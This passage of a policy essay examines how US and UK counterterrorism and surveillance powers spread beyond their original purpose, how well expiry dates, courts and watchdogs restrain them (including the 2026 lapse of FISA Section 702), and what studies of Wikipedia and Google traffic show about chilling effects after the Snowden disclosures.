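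Press coverage of the opinion focused on 278,000 improper searches. Most accounts dated them to 2020 and early 2021, though some described them as spread over several years. The figure counts each time staff searched without an adequate reason. An analyst can run thousands of names at once, and if each donor's name counted as one search, that single batch made up about 7 per cent of the total. The figure does not show how many people were searched for, because an analyst can look for one person under a name, a phone number and an email address. Nor does it show how many Americans' messages the FBI read, because a search may return nothing.

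The FBI attributed many of the errors to confusion about the rules. In 2021 and 2022 it stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, made staff write down a reason, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American. The number of distinct search terms the FBI used for Americans fell from about 2.96 million in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 the next year, and has since dropped below 10,000. These totals include proper searches, so they cannot be compared directly with the 278,000.

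Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has told Congress that "over 99 percent" of its searches now comply with the rules. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that this rate leaves out the searches that staff made with the uncounted filter. The rate is calculated from the log, and those searches were not logged. According to the commentary, the CIA and the NSA also used such tools, and the court criticised them in a ruling that the government has not published.

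### Drug cartels as terrorist organisations

Governments can also apply existing counterterrorism powers to new groups by designating them as terrorists. On 20 February 2025 the US State Department designated eight criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations: six Mexican drug cartels, the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and MS-13, which has roots in Los Angeles and El Salvador. It added groups in Haiti and Ecuador later that year.

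Designation blocks a group's assets and bars its members from the country. It also makes knowingly giving the group "material support", which includes money, transport and lodging, a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Congress designed that offence for people who fund or assist violent political movements. But cartels extort money from farmers, shopkeepers and migrants across large areas, so many people who pay them are their victims.

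The legal test for designating a foreign terrorist organization is loose enough to cover cartels, though they don't fit it easily. A group qualifies if it engages in terrorist activity and threatens American citizens or national security, which the statute defines to include economic interests. Terrorist activity includes using a weapon to endanger people "other than for mere personal monetary gain", but cartels exist to make money. The government argues that cartels go beyond ordinary profit-seeking because they also kill officials, control territory and intimidate whole populations.

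In September 2025, American forces began destroying boats that the administration said were carrying drugs for groups it had designated as terrorist organisations. By the end of the year, the strikes had killed more than 100 people. The administration claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels, although Congress had not authorised one. A terrorist designation does not authorise military force and was not the legal basis for the strikes, but it helped officials present suspected smugglers as enemy fighters.

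### NSPM-7 and domestic opponents

No American statute lets the government designate a purely domestic group as a terrorist organisation. National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump signed on 25 September 2025, instead directs existing agencies to pursue domestic targets. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), cites the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, two attempts on Trump's life and attacks on immigration officers. It attributes such violence to organised campaigns and calls for investigating "all participants in these criminal and terroristic conspiracies", including the organisations and funders behind them.

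Haas (2026), in *The Trump administration's global campaign against 'radical left terrorism'*, describes the memorandum NSPM-7 as a major conceptual shift, because earlier American counterterrorism had mainly targeted foreign threats, and notes that Congress did not approve it. Common Dreams' *'Nothing and No One Is Off the Table for NSPM-7'*, an otherwise hostile account, acknowledges that the memorandum creates no new legal powers by itself. But it changes whom investigators are told to look for. It lists "anti-Americanism", "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity" among the signs of political violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. Millions of law-abiding people hold views that could fit those descriptions.

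By November 2026 agencies were acting on NSPM-7. *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, cites a New York Times report on an internal memo from the IRS, the US tax authority. According to the report, IRS investigators on an NSPM-7 task force had at least four criminal investigations under way, had referred tax-exempt groups for audit and were reviewing the financial records of people arrested at immigration protests. In Minnesota, homeland security agents went to activists' meetings undercover and compiled files on people who attended. FIRE accepts that some of the tax cases may involve real crimes, since the government has not said whom it is investigating.

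The Prairieland case in Texas is a less clear example than critics suggest. Between The Lines' *Trump Executive Order Criminalizes Dissent, Suppresses Constitutionally Protected Free Speech* links it to NSPM-7 and reports that 15 defendants received prison sentences totalling more than 556 years. But the case arose from a gathering outside an immigration detention centre on 4 July 2025, nearly three months before Trump signed the memorandum. Someone at the gathering shot and wounded a police officer, and any government would have investigated the shooting. The undercover work in Minnesota is stronger evidence of spread, because attendance at a meeting was the only apparent reason for opening many of the files.

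### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action, founded in 2020, breaks into and damages sites it links to Israel's military, mainly factories of the arms company Elbit Systems. In June 2025 its activists entered a Royal Air Force base and caused £7 million of damage to aircraft. The government banned the group the following month under the Terrorism Act 2000. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it now carries a sentence of up to 14 years in prison.

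The Terrorism Act 2000 counts serious damage to property as terrorism if it is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political or similar cause, so a group can be banned without violence against people. Raza Husain, the lawyer for Palestine Action's co-founder Huda Ammori, told the Supreme Court that only three of the group's 385 actions over five years had met the definition, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). He added that none of the nearly 100 other banned organisations had been banned solely for damaging property. Yeni Şafak's *Palestine Action challenges UK terror ban at Supreme Court* reports that he compared the group to the suffragettes, who used similar or more extreme tactics.

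James Eadie, for the government, disputed that the group was non-violent. During a raid on an Elbit factory at Filton, near Bristol, in August 2024, one activist hit a police officer with a sledgehammer and fractured her spine. Four of the raiders went to prison in June 2026, and the judge found that their crimes had a terrorist connection. On 3 December a jury convicted eight more people over a raid in Kent that caused over £1 million of damage.

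In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban on Palestine Action disproportionate because it interfered substantially with free expression and assembly. Five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling in June, calling the interference "justified and proportionate" (The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026)). The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal in November but had not ruled by early December, so the ban remained in force. The United States also designated the group in August.

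The ban affected far more people than those who break into factories. Police made more than 3,600 arrests for supporting the group in the year to June 2026, many of people holding signs, according to Home Office figures cited in *Britain's Crackdown on Palestine Solidarity* (HR NEWS). Campaigners put the total at about 4,200 by early November. In an ordinary year, British police make a few hundred terrorism arrests in total. Most of those arrested were therefore terrorism suspects only because they were supporters, in the legal sense, of a group banned for other people's conduct.

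### Why powers spread

A new surveillance programme needs money, staff and usually a law, but a government may need none of these to use an existing programme for a second purpose. When an FBI analyst became curious about the donors to a campaign, the government had already paid to collect the messages, the companies had handed them over and the search tool was ready to use. The analyst had almost nothing to lose by searching on weak grounds, and the donors could not object because they did not know about the search.

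If powers spread more when they are easy to use, a little extra effort should reduce their use, and judging by the FBI's figures, it did. Most of the fall came in the year after searches stopped including the data by default, although agents could still choose to include it. If most of the earlier searches had been important, agents would probably have kept making them. The comparison is imperfect because a single investigation into foreign hacking accounted for about 1.9 million of the searches in 2021, but the drop was large even without it.

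Vague legal triggers also help these powers spread. Feingold warned in 2001 that the government could meet the test for a secret search "in virtually every case", since notifying a suspect nearly always makes an investigation harder. The refusal rate in 2023, about one request in 230, is consistent with his warning, though careful applications would also produce few refusals. In Britain, the wide definition of terrorism leaves the choice of which groups to ban largely to the home secretary. Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, argues that the appeal ruling leaves ministers with broad powers under an already broad law. In November 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Committee criticised vaguely worded laws against "extremism" and "undesirable" organisations more generally (UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case*).

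Legislators often word counterterrorism laws vaguely because they cannot predict the next attack, and a definition that fits only the last one would soon be useless. The vague wording also lets a later government apply the laws to people the original legislators never discussed.

### Telling authorised extension from misuse

Defenders of these powers reply that extending a power to a new use is not in itself an abuse. In April 2024, Congress openly added the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths to the definition of foreign intelligence, and those drugs were killing far more Americans each year than terrorists had killed in 2001. Parliament included property damage in its definition of terrorism in 2000, after a public debate. Defenders also argue that the police should not have to ignore a serious crime because the best tool for investigating it came from a law about a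 different crime.

The reply is sound for some cases but not others, depending on whether the law's wording allowed the use and whether the legislature had that use in mind when it voted.

| Use | Did the wording allow it? | Did the legislature vote with this use in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret searches in drug cases | Yes | Yes, over objections that the power covered all crimes |
| Poole's surveillance of a family | No, the tribunal ruled | No |
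| FBI search for 19,000 donors | No, for all but eight search terms | No |
| Designation of drug cartels | Arguably | No, the State Department decided |
| Investigations under NSPM-7 | Depends on the evidence in each one | No |
| Ban on Palestine Action | Yes, the Court of Appeal ruled; the Supreme Court has yet to decide | Only partly |

The donor search and the Poole case were misuse, because staff broke existing rules. Congress allowed secret searches for drugs, rightly or wrongly, so these were an authorised extension or simply an authorised use. Better enforcement would have prevented the misuse, but only a change in the law could stop the drug searches.

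The remaining cases are harder because the executive made the decisive choice, relying on wording that a legislature had approved years earlier. Even a vote may not settle whether legislators accept the wider use. The House of Commons approved the ban on Palestine Action by 385 votes to 26, but ministers had put it in the same order as bans on two violent far-right groups, so members could not reject one without rejecting all three. A separate vote on each group would have made Parliament's view clear, as would a rule requiring fresh approval before officials use a terrorism power for something else. Congress did roughly this when it added drugs to Section 702.

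Either approach depends on records of what officials used a power for. Americans can argue about Section 213 because judges must report the offence behind each warrant. Nobody can check whether the FBI's unlogged filter searches were proper.

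## How well expiry dates, courts and watchdogs limit these powers

A judge reportedly objected to searches of this kind in March 2026, but the government has not published the ruling. Outsiders can restrain a secret power only if they learn how officials use it. An expiry date forces legislators to vote on whether to renew a power, even if nobody has complained about it. Most courts have to wait for someone with a legal interest to bring a case. A watchdog can choose what to investigate but usually cannot stop what it finds.

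### The slow end of Section 215

Congress gave Section 215 of the Patriot Act an expiry date in 2001 and postponed it several times, finally to 15 March 2020. The section covered many kinds of business record, so it mattered to the FBI even after the NSA had abandoned the telephone programme. Four days before the deadline, the House voted 278 to 136 for another extension. In the Senate, an amendment to require a warrant for Americans' web-browsing records got 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needed. The Senate then passed a different version of the bill in May by 80 to 16. Trump threatened a veto, House leaders withdrew the bill, and the two chambers never agreed on another.

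Even then, a transition clause let the FBI go on using the power in any investigation that had begun before the deadline, and for offences that predated it. New investigations had to rely on the narrower law from before 2001, which covered only the records of transport, hotel, storage and vehicle-hire companies. Unlike an investigation into a single bombing, which eventually closes, one into al-Qaeda as an organisation may stay open for decades. When nobody expects a threat to end, such a clause can therefore preserve much of a power that has officially expired.

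### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an end date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each deadline gave critics a chance to bargain. In April 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required agencies to get a warrant before searching the stored messages for information about an American, so the amendment failed. But the law that passed tightened the rules for FBI searches and set the next deadline only two years away, on 20 April 2026.

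As that date approached, Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted an 18-month extension with no changes but could not get it (Newsmax, *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt*, 2026). In the early hours of 17 April, more than a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year version with limited reforms. About 20 Republicans then joined most Democrats to defeat the 18-month bill. House leaders had refused to allow another vote on a warrant requirement. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House settled for a ten-day extension.

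On 29 April the House approved a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191. According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), the bill required an FBI lawyer's approval for targeted reviews of Americans' information and a written justification for each search, but not a warrant. It allowed prison sentences of up to five years for misuse. To win over rebels in his own party, Johnson had also attached a ban on a digital dollar, an unrelated measure that the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly rejected.

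On 30 April Congress extended Section 702 until 12 June. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. By then Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend the law unless he reversed the choice. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day. Nineteen Republicans voted against the extension and only seven Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

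The expiry date worked as intended, since the government lost a vote and the law ended. But the result is weak evidence of what Congress thought of the surveillance. In April, 42 Democrats had supported a three-year extension. If 35 more of them had voted for the short extension in June instead of against it, it would have passed by 233 to 183. The quarrel over Pulte probably decided the vote, although it mattered only because Republican rebels who objected on privacy grounds had made the margin thin.

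### Why the surveillance continued

The agencies kept collecting messages after Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or directive in force at that point "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year of surveillance on 17 March, about a month before the law's original deadline. The surveillance can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed.

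Some legislators doubted that this would work. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, thought the companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. Jim Himes, its senior Democrat, said no court had tested the theory. But the Congressional Research Service found that the transition clause expressly preserves this protection and lets the surveillance court punish companies that refuse to comply. The court had also upheld similar wording in 2008, after an earlier temporary law expired. The Brennan Center called the prospect of long litigation a red herring for the same reason.

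In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, though he worried that companies might refuse to cooperate. His testimony undercuts the warnings that a lapse would immediately blind the agencies. But the agencies still have Section 702, so the testimony cannot show how they would manage without it. The court's approval also made it easier to vote no, since nobody could plausibly blame the June vote for an attack that summer.

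The harder test comes in March 2027, when, without a new law, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target. In June the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A president who signed one might continue some of the surveillance on his own authority and with less court supervision, much as the telephone-records programme began.

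### Renewal through the defence bill

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before then. Himes, who is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, expects a "very different 702" if the new Congress writes it. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

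Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also sees a larger bill as the only way to renew the law this year. Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubts that it can pass at all. Trump said in June that he would oppose a renewal without his elections bill attached. Demand Progress and 26 other groups wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November to oppose using the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who has held up earlier renewals, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

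Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) listed it as an open question on 4 December. Party leaders were also considering combining the defence bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If they added Section 702 as well, a member who wanted a warrant requirement could object only by voting against soldiers' pay and the government's budget. The expiry date would then be a much weaker check, because few members would vote on the merits of the surveillance.

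### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter form of expiry in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend them for two months, but the next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Ackerman took the idea from South Africa's constitution, which requires 60 per cent for later extensions. He reasoned that nearly everyone supports emergency powers in a real crisis, and that a growing minority should be able to end them as the danger recedes.

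Section 702 is a statute that Congress renews every few years, so his rule would need adapting. Counting its passage in 2008 as the first vote and each main renewal as a further step gives these results:

| Vote | Share needed | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, first passage | More than 50% | 293–129 (69.4%) | 69–28 (71.1%) |
| 2012 | 60% | 301–118 (71.8%) | 73–23 (76.0%) |
| January 2018 | 70% | 256–164 (61.0%) | 65–34 (65.7%) |
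| April 2024 | 80% | 273–147 (65.0%) | 60–34 (63.8%) |
| 29 April 2026 | 80% | 235–191 (55.2%) | No vote on passage |

Under this version of the rule, Section 702 would have ended in January 2018. If the count had started later, so that the 2024 renewal needed 60 per cent, that renewal would have passed both chambers. The House vote of April 2026, which fell below 60 per cent, would then have been 64 votes short of the required 70 per cent.

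The table leaves out a four-month extension that Congress put into the defence bill in December 2023. That bill passed the House by 310 to 118 (72 per cent) and the Senate by 87 to 13 (87 per cent). Most members who backed it were voting for the defence budget, so Ackerman's rule would work only if Congress had to vote on each power separately.

Members might also have voted differently under a higher threshold, knowing that a protest vote could end the programme. A higher threshold also lets a small group demand more for its support. Even under simple majority rule, the digital dollar, the Pulte appointment and Trump's elections bill all became bargaining chips in 2026. At 80 per cent, just over a fifth of either chamber could hold out for something unrelated.

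A legislature could also avoid Ackerman's rule by passing a permanent law with a simple majority, as the British Parliament did in 2000. Ackerman wanted to put the rule in an ordinary statute, which a later majority could amend. It would bind Congress firmly only if it were part of the Constitution.

### Suing over secret surveillance

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because their work involved confidential conversations with foreigners whom the government was likely to watch. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful. The majority required an injury that was "certainly impending" and found that the plaintiffs' claim relied on a series of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the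 surveillance court's approval, and succeed in intercepting communications that included the plaintiffs' own. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad and talk in person, but the majority held that spending money to avoid a danger they could not prove did not give them a right to sue.

Only the government knew whether those guesses were right. It had assured the Court that judges would still review the law, because prosecutors had to notify any defendant against whom they used evidence from Section 702. But prosecutors had not been giving this notice, and the Justice Department changed its policy only later in 2013.

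One defendant who then learned of the surveillance was Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who had pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the government could lawfully collect his messages to foreign targets, but that searching the stored messages for his needed separate justification under the Constitution. The trial judge then ruled that the FBI needed court approval and probable cause for each search using an American's identifier, unless a recognised exception applied. She found that Hasbajrami's rights had been violated, more than 13 years after his arrest, but she let the evidence against him stand and his conviction did not change. According to the Congressional Research Service, she was the first judge to require such approval for these searches. The case is back before the appeals court.

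A leaked document can give plaintiffs the proof of surveillance that those in *Clapper* lacked. Snowden's documents included a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' telephone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could prove that the government had collected records of its calls. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled in its favour, holding that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection.

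Plaintiffs have to prove less under European human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone used it on them, if it could affect them and they have no effective remedy at home. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court found that Britain's system for intercepting internet traffic in bulk violated privacy and press freedom. Ministers, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not have to describe the types of search term that analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior approval to use a term that identified a particular person.

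But the judges also held that bulk interception is lawful in principle if safeguards cover every stage. Governments could therefore keep such a system by adding those safeguards, which disappointed campaigners who had hoped to end it. The ruling also came late, since Parliament had replaced the law in 2016 and already required judges to approve warrants.

British courts had their greatest effect on indefinite detention without trial, a power that nobody could hide. After September 2001, Parliament let ministers use it against foreign terrorism suspects they could not deport. Ministers detained fewer than 20 men, many of them at Belmarsh prison in London. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the power was disproportionate and discriminatory, because it did not cover British suspects, some of whom were just as dangerous. All but one of the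 judges in the majority still accepted, or were unwilling to reject, the government's claim that the country faced an emergency.

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the ruling did not free anyone. However, the detention power was due to expire in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it, and the government decided to replace it. The new law allowed control orders, which could include curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. These were milder than prison, but they could be applied to more people, because the government responded to the finding of discrimination partly by letting ministers impose them on British citizens as well.

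### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can review surveillance without a plaintiff because Section 702 required its approval every year. It can also read secret files and withhold approval. In late 2016 the government admitted to the court that NSA analysts had broken the rules for searching messages that merely mentioned a target, some of which were between Americans. The court delayed its approval, and in the spring of 2017 the NSA stopped collecting such messages.

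In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to the agencies' search filters but approved another year of surveillance. The court and the agencies disagree about whether narrowing a foreign target's messages to those exchanged with one American counts as a search for that American. Such a search would require the usual approvals and records.

The ruling is secret, but a letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee confirms that it exists. Senator Ron Wyden's office published the letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Wyden, who sits on the committee, has described the ruling in general terms, first in a Senate speech (Wyden, 2026, in *FISA*) and then in a letter to colleagues (Wyden, 2026). Most of the detail comes from reporting by The New York Times and Wired. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing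 Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises their findings.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The court issued a classified opinion and order on 17 March 2026 | Confirmed in the committee leaders' letter |
| It found "major compliance problems" affecting Americans' rights | Wyden's public description |
| It described "serious abuses" | Wyden's public description, with details only in a classified letter |
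| Analysts used filters to reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records | Press reports |
| The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters | Press reports |
| The Justice Department appealed | Press reports, with no known outcome |
| How many Americans the searches affected | Unknown |

Wyden is a long-standing critic of the programme, so his wording may be harsher than the court's. But the committee's leaders, who support Section 702, also asked the government to release the ruling by 15 May, which it did not do. Federal law then gave the government until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. In July the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, told senators that he expected to meet that deadline, but the government missed it too.

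Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff suggested in October that the administration hoped to renew Section 702 before anyone could read the ruling. A pending appeal or a slow review of classified details could also explain the delay, but neither obviously prevents the government from publishing a summary. Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet listed the FBI's compliance rate in its searches for Americans as 98.9 per cent. Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's objections.

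The Brennan Center, relying on the press reports, says the FBI adopted the disputed filter after the Justice Department had shut down a similar one. If so, the court let the programme continue for a year despite a repeat of a known problem. Refusing approval over how analysts handled some Americans' messages would have interrupted surveillance of nearly 350,000 foreign targets. Judges will rarely want to do that, which weakens the yearly review because its force depends on the threat of refusal.

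### Watchdogs and their access

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could test the government's claims about the telephone records because its members had security clearances and could read the case files. But the Board, which Congress made an independent agency in 2007, had no working membership until 2012 and no full-time chairman until May 2013, a month before the first Snowden documents appeared. By then the NSA had been collecting the records under court orders for seven years.

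The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can only advise, and a president can disable it without changing the law. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. Two of them sued and won in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer. PCLOB staff issued a report on the Section 702 programme in their own name before its April 2026 deadline, which suggests that the Board still had no quorum. Staff could describe the rules, including a new requirement for independent legal advisers in the surveillance court's yearly reviews, but Congress began the renewal debate without the kind of judgement the full Board had given in 2014 and 2023.

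In October 2025 the office of the Justice Department's inspector general, which also has inside access, reviewed the FBI's searches for Americans and put compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April. According to IBTimes UK, it also found that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff and that the bureau was folding it into another division. The inspector general's office would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", and that caution was justified if the reports about unlogged filter searches are right.

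An inspector general can publish findings and recommend changes but cannot order them. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, though not the one at the Justice Department.

Britain relies mainly on one person, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The reviewer is usually a senior lawyer who works part-time, has access to secret material and reports every year on how officials use the terrorism laws. Ministers appoint the reviewer but must lay the reports before Parliament.

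In 2015 David Anderson, the reviewer at the time, recommended that judges approve interception warrants. Parliament partly adopted this the next year, requiring a judge's approval as well as a minister's. In 2014 Anderson had also argued that an intention merely to influence the government, without some element of coercion, should not be enough to meet the definition of terrorism. Ministers kept the wording, which later helped them to ban Palestine Action. Anderson's predecessor, Lord Carlile, had complained repeatedly that police overused a power to search people without suspicion. The government suspended that power in 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it.

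### Where the limits held

Access to secret files allowed the reviewers and the Oversight Board to find faults, but their advice took effect only when someone else could act on it. The clearest case is the end of the telephone programme in 2015. Snowden's leak had made the programme public, the Board had tested the government's examples against the files, and an appeals court had just ruled the collection unlawful. Section 215 then expired on 1 June, and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next day. Nobody can say how much each event contributed, but ministers and agencies had survived critical reports and routine renewals many times when these came separately.

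The Belmarsh ruling put pressure on ministers for a similar reason. The judges could not end the detentions, but ministers would soon have had to ask Parliament to renew a power that the country's highest court had condemned. By contrast, Parliament renewed the Northern Ireland powers year after year in votes that ministers had little reason to fear.

A vote that the government can lose therefore seems to matter more than the expiry date. Publication matters because it gives legislators a reason to vote no and people outside government something to challenge in court. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, some of which became known only through an illegal leak, which no legislature can write into law. Failures that stayed secret would be missing from this evidence.

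The lapse of Section 702 fits this pattern only partly. The government lost a vote on a power its agencies were using heavily, which is rare. But most members of Congress had to decide without a public account of what the surveillance court had found, and the court's approval delayed the consequences of their decision. If Congress has not renewed the law by 17 March 2027, it will have to decide whether to let the agencies lose the power itself.

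## Measured harm to the people watched

Legislators voting on a surveillance power usually hear from the agencies about the attacks it may have prevented, but they rarely see an estimate of how much it has harmed the people watched. Researchers can get part of that estimate from police records. To measure chilling effects, they have to work out what people would have done if they had not felt watched.

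### Wikipedia traffic after June 2013

Few internet users knew about the NSA's surveillance before the Snowden disclosures in June 2013, so researchers could compare people's behavior before and after that month. If knowing about surveillance deters people, they should have read less about sensitive subjects afterward.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied views of 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles ranged from "dirty bomb" to "Nigeria" and had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 people to rate the topics from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.95 for how likely reading about the topics was to cause trouble with the government, and 2.62 for how likely respondents were to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring. Both averages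 are below the midpoint of the scale.

Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after. But an average can fall simply because readers were already losing interest, so Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before an event and another after it:

views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × (months since the event)

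*D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The starting level is *a*, the monthly trend before the event is *b*, the sudden change is *c*, and the change in the trend is *d*. If the disclosures frightened readers, *c* should be negative, and if the fear lasted, *d* may be negative too.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend before | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −34% | Rising | Rising more slowly |
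| The same without "Hamas" | −24% | Rising | Falling |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | −26% | Rising | Falling |
| 23 on domestic security agencies | −19% | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | Falling | Falling |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Rising | Rising |

Penney removed the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sent its readership from a typical 72,000 views a month to 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. Without that article, the downward trend after June 2013 became statistically significant. He took this as a sign of a long-term and possibly permanent effect.

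Traffic to the whole site also fell in June 2013, by about 15 per cent. Penney subtracts this from the 26 per cent fall for the most sensitive articles and links the remaining 11 percentage points to surveillance. The articles on security agencies are a closer comparison, but they support his conclusion less clearly than he suggests. He describes their 19 per cent fall as statistically insignificant, but his table gives it a p-value of 0.01, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall becomes insignificant only after a correction for correlation between neighbouring months. By his figures, traffic to the terrorism articles fell about 7 points more than traffic to the security articles without that correction, and about 18 points more with it.

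The most detailed criticism of the study came from a lawsuit. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and submitted the study as evidence in Penney (2018), *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*. The Justice Department hired a statistician to respond, and Salzberg (2019), *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the first disclosure. He mentions the Boston Marathon bombing that April as one possible reason for the peak. A spike near the end of the pre-June period tilts that period's trend line upwards, so the model predicts too many views for June and exaggerates the fall. Penney's model also assumes a single break in June, so it could not detect a break in any other month.

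Salzberg also objects that the comparison articles followed different trends even before the disclosures, and that combining 48 dissimilar articles hides what happened to each one. When he extended the data to 2018, he found no long-term decline from the earlier level. Penney replied that combining the articles is the right way to look for an overall effect. Salzberg, who was a witness for the defendant, did not offer a model of his own, so he has not shown that the effect was zero. The lawsuit ended in 2023 without a trial, after the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that the case could not proceed without exposing state secrets.

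The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but notes that it counted only views from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual shift cannot explain a sudden drop, but it would push the later trend downwards. The contrast with Wikipedia's growing total traffic is also misleading, because that total included phones. A temporary fall in reading about terrorism is therefore plausible, but the evidence for a permanent one is weak.

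### Google searches

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker did a similar study of Google searches. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate each term's sensitivity. After June 2013, users became less likely to search for terms they believed might get them into trouble with the American government. Penney puts the fall at about 5 per cent.

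Some news coverage went much further, and StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Searches in general kept growing while the sensitive ones fell slightly. StatsChat found the change only in the United States, whereas the abstract describes it as a cross-national result. In a note published in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker acknowledged many reasons to expect no change.

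Google publishes these figures only as an index from 0 to 100, so nobody can convert the fall into a number of searches. Some users may have switched to another search engine. The study also does not give fully independent support to Penney's, because both used the same government keyword list and date.

Other research suggests that the effect was short-lived. Penney cites a 2015 study by Sören Preibusch, who looked at searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities. People changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures, but the change "faded quickly". Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* reports that search interest in the NSA later settled at 19 on a scale where the peak was 100.

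All these studies measure how people reacted to news about surveillance that had already been running for years. The surveillance could not have deterred anyone who did not know about it. The method is also poorly suited to a permanent regime that everyone knows about. If people have always avoided certain subjects, there is no earlier period to compare with, and a large effect would look like normal behaviour.

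### Informers in East Germany

Comparing places instead of dates is one way to avoid this problem. By 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. Most informers reported on people they knew, and someone could lose a university place, a career or their freedom because of a bad report.

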